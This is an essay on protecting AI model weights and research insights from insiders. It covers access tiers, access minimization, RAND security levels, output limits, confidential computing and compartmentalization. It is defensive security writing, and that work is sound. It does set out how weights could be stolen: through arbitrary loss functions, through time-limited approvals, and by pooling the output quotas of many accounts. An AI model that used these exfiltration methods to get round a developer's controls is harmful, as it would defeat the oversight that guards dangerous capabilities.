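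The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already distinguishes insiders partly by their access. Companies that sign it are expected to state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. Its measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. This is close to ranking insiders by access, but it only separates people who need a check from those who don't. A company could use the four tiers to decide how thorough each check should be.

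The same Code commits companies to giving outside evaluators enough access to do their work, including access to a model's internals where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define what access is appropriate. A developer could state the evaluator's tier in the contract and apply the same checks and time limits as it does to its own employees in that tier.

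## What access minimization would demand

Once a company has sorted its employees, suppliers and evaluators into tiers, it can watch the people in the highest tiers more closely, or it can redesign its work and systems so that fewer people need sensitive access, and need it for less time. The second approach is access minimization. Researchers may lose tools they rely on, but the company no longer has to judge the skill and honesty of so many of them.

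### How it differs from least privilege

Least privilege, which limits people to the permissions their jobs need, is a much older rule. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote the classic statement of it in 1975, and RAND already asks for it at SL1.

A company that follows least privilege gives employees only the access their jobs require, but it doesn't redesign the jobs to require less. Suppose that 40 researchers look for faults in a model by opening its weight files. Under least privilege, the company can give all 40 permission to read the files. To minimize access, it would first ask why the work requires them. It might build a tool that runs the researchers' tests on the machine that holds the weights and returns only the results. None of the 40 would then need the files, so least privilege would require the company to withdraw their permissions. If it built the tool but left the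 permissions in place, all 40 could still read the files.

Anthropic's policy already mentions "weight access minimization", and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes some of the controls the company introduced to protect its weights.

### Finding the people and the copies

The company first lists everyone who can reach the weights, including the administrators, technicians and AI agents that a list of permissions would miss. It can't finish this list until it knows where every copy of the weights is, because each copy may have different administrators. RAND describes moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls.

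The next step is to remove spare copies. At SL2, where researchers may still make their own copies, the company must either block copies that lack the required protections or search for them regularly. At SL3, it may keep only a few centrally managed copies, such as one each for training, research and serving customers, and staff can't make more on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve a new copy for a new data center.

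Some companies may have been far from minimizing access in 2025. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 onward. She did not say how common this was, but she has a good view of the industry because she co-leads a task force of around 40 people who want to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5.

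Copies of a model held outside the company can also leak. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI developer, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Even perfect control over Mistral's own staff would not have prevented that leak.

RAND suggests that companies put fake weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use, with an alarm that goes off if anybody opens the files. Most staff would not know about the trap. RAND includes the idea at SL3 but notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

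### Temporary access and the people who grant it

The next step is to end standing access. Anthropic described a system for this in May 2025. An employee who needs the model weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission ends automatically after a limited time.

This works well against an intruder who takes over the employee's account, because on an ordinary day the account will have no active permission. Reviewers can also compare the stated reason with what the employee did. But a time limit is much weaker against a dishonest employee. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary between servers, a 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy, so an hour's approval would be more than enough. The company also has to limit how much data the employee can move.

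A company then has to shrink the group that can grant access, which includes the people who approve requests and those who can change the software that enforces the approvals. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass two-person approval, for instance by forcing a change through or opening files without the standard tools. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways to bypass them. Anyone who can use such an exception belongs on a company's list, whatever their official permissions.

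AI models may belong in the ranking of insiders too. For code that affects its security systems, Anthropic introduced extra reviews, digital signatures on changes and designated teams responsible for critical parts. It also used its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That saves time, but if a company let an AI model's approval replace a second person's, an employee could get a change approved by deceiving the model instead of a colleague.

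The group of approvers can't be arbitrarily small. A week has 168 hours, so a company that wants two approvers at work at all times needs at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. It could manage with fewer if it refused requests at night, but then it might not be able to repair a failed service until morning.

### Three ways to use weights without reading them

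Most people who work with a model need to use its weights but don't need to take the files away. RAND offers three options for the restricted interfaces it requires at SL3, and a company can combine them.

| Option | What staff can do | What prevents a copy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Approved functions | Run or train the model through a few reviewed functions | The functions don't return the weights | Reviewers may overlook a way to misuse one |
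| B. Limited output | Run any code on the weights | Only a little data can leave | Users have to ration their results |
| C. Isolated network | Work with the weights freely | The network has no outside connections, and guards keep devices from entering or leaving | High cost, and hard to extend to many people |

Option A suits routine work. A customer-facing service needs only one function that takes text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who want to train the model further need two more. One takes numbers that represent an input and returns the results from the model's last layer. The other takes a correction to those results and works backward to show how the input should have differed. Researchers can learn a lot from these two functions without seeing the model's weights.

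It is difficult to decide which functions are safe. A function that returns only one weight at a time is still unsafe, because an engineer could call it repeatedly until he had them all. RAND gives a subtler example involving the loss function, a formula used in training to score how far the model's output is from the desired one. If researchers can write any loss function and see the scores, they can easily use them to work out the weights. A reviewer has to anticipate such tricks, and an employee who can't devise one might get the idea from an AI model.

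Option B avoids this problem because the company doesn't need to understand the researchers' code. Researchers can upload whatever they want to a secure server, and the company limits how much data comes out. A successful trick would still reveal the weights, but only very slowly.

Under option C, staff work in a room whose computers have no outside network and no working USB or Bluetooth connections. RAND assumes that people can carry little information out in their heads or on paper. That is a safe assumption for weights, since copying a model with 500 billion of them by hand, at 1,000 a day, would take more than a million years. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the protection depends almost entirely on searching people at the door. RAND expects it to become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying digital technology.

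### How long a slow theft would take

Arithmetic can show how well option B works. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight, which means it has 500 billion weights. A thief doesn't need all 16 bits, because models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. Rounding reduces the thief's target to 250 gigabytes, and RAND advises companies to plan for this.

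If *n* people can each take out *q* gigabytes a month, the number of months they need to steal a copy of *S* gigabytes is

*T* = *S* / (*n* × *q*).

RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 250 months, or about 21 years, to steal the model, which would probably be worthless by then. RAND also suggests limiting how many accounts have a quota, for example to 50. Fifty researchers working together would need only five months. Halving either the quota or the number of accounts would double that time. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could steal the model just as quickly without the researchers' cooperation.

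The target may be even smaller, because many large models consist of parts that specialize in different inputs. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and it recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. For the 1-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which 50 accounts could take in two months.

RAND gives several sample limits, for different purposes and levels. Applied to this model, they produce very different results:

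| Sample limit | Output in a year | Time to take 250 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour from one server (SL3) | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1 percent of the weights' size a year (SL3) | 10 GB | 25 years | 10 years |
| One researcher with 1 GB a month (SL3) | 12 GB | 21 years | 8 years |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 50 GB | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each (SL3) | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |
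| 50 GB a month from an isolated network (SL5) | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |

The SL3 figures are inconsistent for a model of this size. The 1 percent cap is supposed to cover everyone's combined output, but one researcher's quota exceeds it, and 50 quotas add up to 60 times the cap. The cap would equal those 50 quotas only if the model were 60 terabytes.

RAND's hourly limit also doesn't match the reasoning behind it. RAND justifies tight limits for individual researchers partly on the grounds that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. But 400 kilobytes an hour is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, a second, which is nearly nine times that speed. Somebody may have confused bits with bytes. The mistake does little harm, since the hourly limit is still the strictest in the table, but a company that copied all of RAND's examples into its policy would have contradictory rules.

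At SL4, RAND would enforce the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster, and would apply it to every connection, including the one that serves customers. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 260 English words, a second. A data center serving the public would need far more. The company could divide the data center into separate units, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance, but a thief could then take a different part of the model from each unit. Five units could release 250 gigabytes a year.

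A company at SL5 must have all the protections from SL4 as well as the monthly limit, which looks surprisingly generous by itself. Several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and each disk or other device that carries it can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. A thief would have to get 25 full 10-gigabyte disks past the reviewers to remove a 4-bit copy.

A company can make headcount matter less by limiting the total amount of data taken out instead of each person's share. If everyone together can take out only 10 gigabytes a year, an attacker with 500 accounts can't steal the model any faster than one with five. Fifty researchers sharing that limit equally would get 200 megabytes each, which is more than 30 million words of text. Someone who reads the model's answers might never notice the limit, but a researcher who studies the model's internal calculations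 could reach it in an afternoon. If a model represents each short piece of text with 16,000 two-byte numbers at each layer, 200 megabytes is enough for one layer's calculations on a text of about 5,000 words. She would have to do her analysis inside the secure environment and take out only the conclusions.

This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagree about how much output limits would disrupt normal work, since both sides could be right about different jobs.

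### Keeping the machines' operators out

Restricted interfaces limit what the company's own researchers can do with model weights, but administrators and technicians still run the machines. Encryption protects weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt them to use them. An administrator or technician who can read the machine's memory can then copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't look into. RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights:

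- The sealed area has to resist physical attacks, such as an attempt to read its contents with laboratory equipment.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the sealed area and never leave it.
- The area must run only code that the company has examined and digitally signed, and that code may output nothing except the model's answers.

In mid-2024, the graphics processors that run most large AI models did not meet the first condition. Their confidential computing could help against an administrator who logged in remotely, but much less against a technician with the right tools. This limitation is relevant to the dispute over whether staff at Anthropic's cloud providers could steal its weights. Better hardware could move thousands of data-center workers out of the highest tier without changing their jobs.

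The third condition creates a new group to watch, because anyone who can both write and sign the approved code could add an instruction to output the weights. With confidential computing, the company would have to watch a much smaller group of people who approve software instead of a large group of machine operators, and it would have to make sure that none of the approvers could act alone.

For SL5, RAND goes further and proposes keeping the weights in a device similar to a hardware security module. Organizations that issue the digital certificates behind secure websites keep their most valuable keys in these modules, which are tamper-resistant and can use a key but never reveal it. The AI device could answer questions and allow limited further training, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights, so nobody, including the company's executives, could read them from it. In 2024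 such devices still had to be developed, and the company would need a separate way to protect the copy of the weights it used during training.

### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 account of its own security is unusually detailed for a company. Besides the approval system, the company had introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, which it considered more experimental than its other measures. It hoped to lower these limits until even an intruder who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already forced Anthropic to learn how data moved out of its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

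These were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic also gave staff role-based permissions under the least-privilege rule and restricted where they could store sensitive data. It required partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including measures against insiders. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, slightly above the 5 percent that RAND suggests for SL3.

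But Anthropic didn't publish the size of its output limit, the number of people who could request the weights, or how long their permission lasted. With those figures, a reader could tell whether the limit would delay a thief by days or decades. The description is also more than a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy the measures were meant to satisfy.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading American developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and others much further behind. This was her own impression, since companies don't publish their levels. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already have the basic measures for protecting research ideas, but those measures include just an informal version of the rule that people see only what they need.

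### What researchers would lose

Many common research tools don't work under any of RAND's three options. Tools for finding faults in models and for interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, are usually built for users who can open all the weights. A company would have to rewrite these tools, move them into an isolated room or stop using them.

The isolated room is the most flexible choice for this work. At SL5, RAND expects companies to put training and at least some interpretability research on a completely isolated network. Researchers there couldn't look something up online or work from home. They might also lose familiar software, because at SL4 RAND would allow only programs that had passed a strict security review. RAND thinks popular machine-learning packages would probably fail, since each depends on so many other pieces of software. Some safety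 research would suffer, so a company could make its models harder to steal but learn less about whether they were safe to use.

The loss also depends on how many people keep their access, and RAND's experts disagreed about cutting the number to the low tens. RAND suggests that better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting many people use the weights but very few copy them.

That answer works better for some groups than for others. Among people who can copy the files, one dishonest person is enough for a theft, so the experts who wanted a very small number have a strong case. Round-the-clock approval by two people would already take up nine of the places. Among people who use an interface with a limit on total output, adding users doesn't speed up a theft, though it raises the chance that one of them will try. A cap of 20 people might therefore be sensible for those who can copy the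 files but needlessly strict for interface users.

Thiergart doubted that AI companies could adopt the strictest government practices. She thought the extreme separation of information typical of US insider-threat programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to be near a data center. A company with strict rules may lose researchers to a rival with looser ones, so each company has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer stricter security.

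### Knowledge that people carry with them

Even a company that let nobody read its weights could lose much of what makes them valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

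Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model at once. Using a stolen technique takes computers, data and engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model. Some valuable techniques can also be explained in a few sentences, so an output limit of 1 gigabyte a month would not stop them from leaking. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an insight as important as the design behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

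Protecting the weights also helps protect the ideas behind them, since someone who has the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques. But it doesn't protect the ideas in code, documents, messages and people's memories. For these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive knowledge into parts and letting people see only the parts they need. They match it to the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) in their framework.

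In one example, an imaginary company has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its rivals. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses training data. She needs to know how the new method's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What someone who took over her account would gain |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague posts the full method in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full method |
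| ISL1 | She reads the full method in the other team's files | The full method and other teams' research |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| ISL3 | A member of the other team prepares a summary without the key details, and software records the transfer | The same, but attempts to collect material from many teams would raise an alarm |
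| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her | The same, but investigators could trace a leaked copy to her |
| ISL5 | Staff who don't know the technical details pass on her request, and others bring the summary on a storage device | Nothing beyond her own compartment without a separate operation against the other team |

The change from ISL1 to ISL2 shows access minimization at work. Answering Dr. Chen's question requires only a description of how the method responds to different data, not the method itself. Once the team's leader sees this, she no longer needs access to the other team's files. The company buys no special equipment, but a manager has to spend some time on the request.

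Higher levels bring more delay. They also cause a less obvious loss of information, because the person who writes the summary has to guess which details matter, and Dr. Chen can't notice something useful in a document she never sees. At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one at a time, and those who transfer may have to wait before joining another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several fields. Their experts disagreed about whether the benefits justified the restrictions, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive.

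The example is an illustration, so it can't show how well compartments would work in practice. It also covers only the person who lacks the secret. Compartments reduce the number of people who know the whole method, but someone always has to know it. The researchers who invented it can still describe it to a friend, and they will still remember it when they leave for another company.

A company-wide AI assistant could undo much of this separation, since Dr. Chen might get the full method by asking it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that companies control the use of sensitive insights as training data from ISL2 onward and, at ISL4, forbid coding assistants that send sensitive work to outside suppliers. A company with strict compartments would probably need a separate assistant for each, or a single assistant that checked the user's permissions before opening any document.

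### Figures a company could publish

A company that has minimized access can show it with a few numbers, without revealing how its defenses work. The figures listed below are suggestions based on the measures above. Each could mislead if the company defined it too generously, so the company would have to publish its definitions too.

| Figure | What outsiders would learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
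| People who could copy the weights alone | The size of the most dangerous group | The company might leave out suppliers' staff |
| People who can grant access or change the software that controls it | How many could create access for themselves or others | Emergency exceptions might let many more people do the same |
| Complete copies of the weights, and organizations that house them | How many places the company has to defend | The count might omit compressed copies and backups |
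| Share of access permissions with no end date | Whether standing access remains | Software might renew temporary permissions automatically |
| Shortest time in which all limited-output users together could remove a usable copy | Whether output limits would delay a theft by weeks or years | The company might assume that a thief needs every bit |
| Machines whose operators could read the weights | How far the company depends on its cloud providers' staff | Protection against remote administrators might not stop a technician |

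Some companies might worry that exact numbers would help an attacker choose a target. They could publish ranges, such as "fewer than 20 people", and give the exact figures to a regulator, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for the number of people in each tier. Ranges would still show the trend. If the number of people who could copy the weights without help rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100, customers and regulators could ask why.

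The time needed to remove a copy would be the most informative figure because it combines the number of users with the limit on each user. It would also be the easiest to test. An auditor could put a dummy file of the same size on the protected system, give testers the same accounts as the researchers, and measure how much of the file they could extract in a week.
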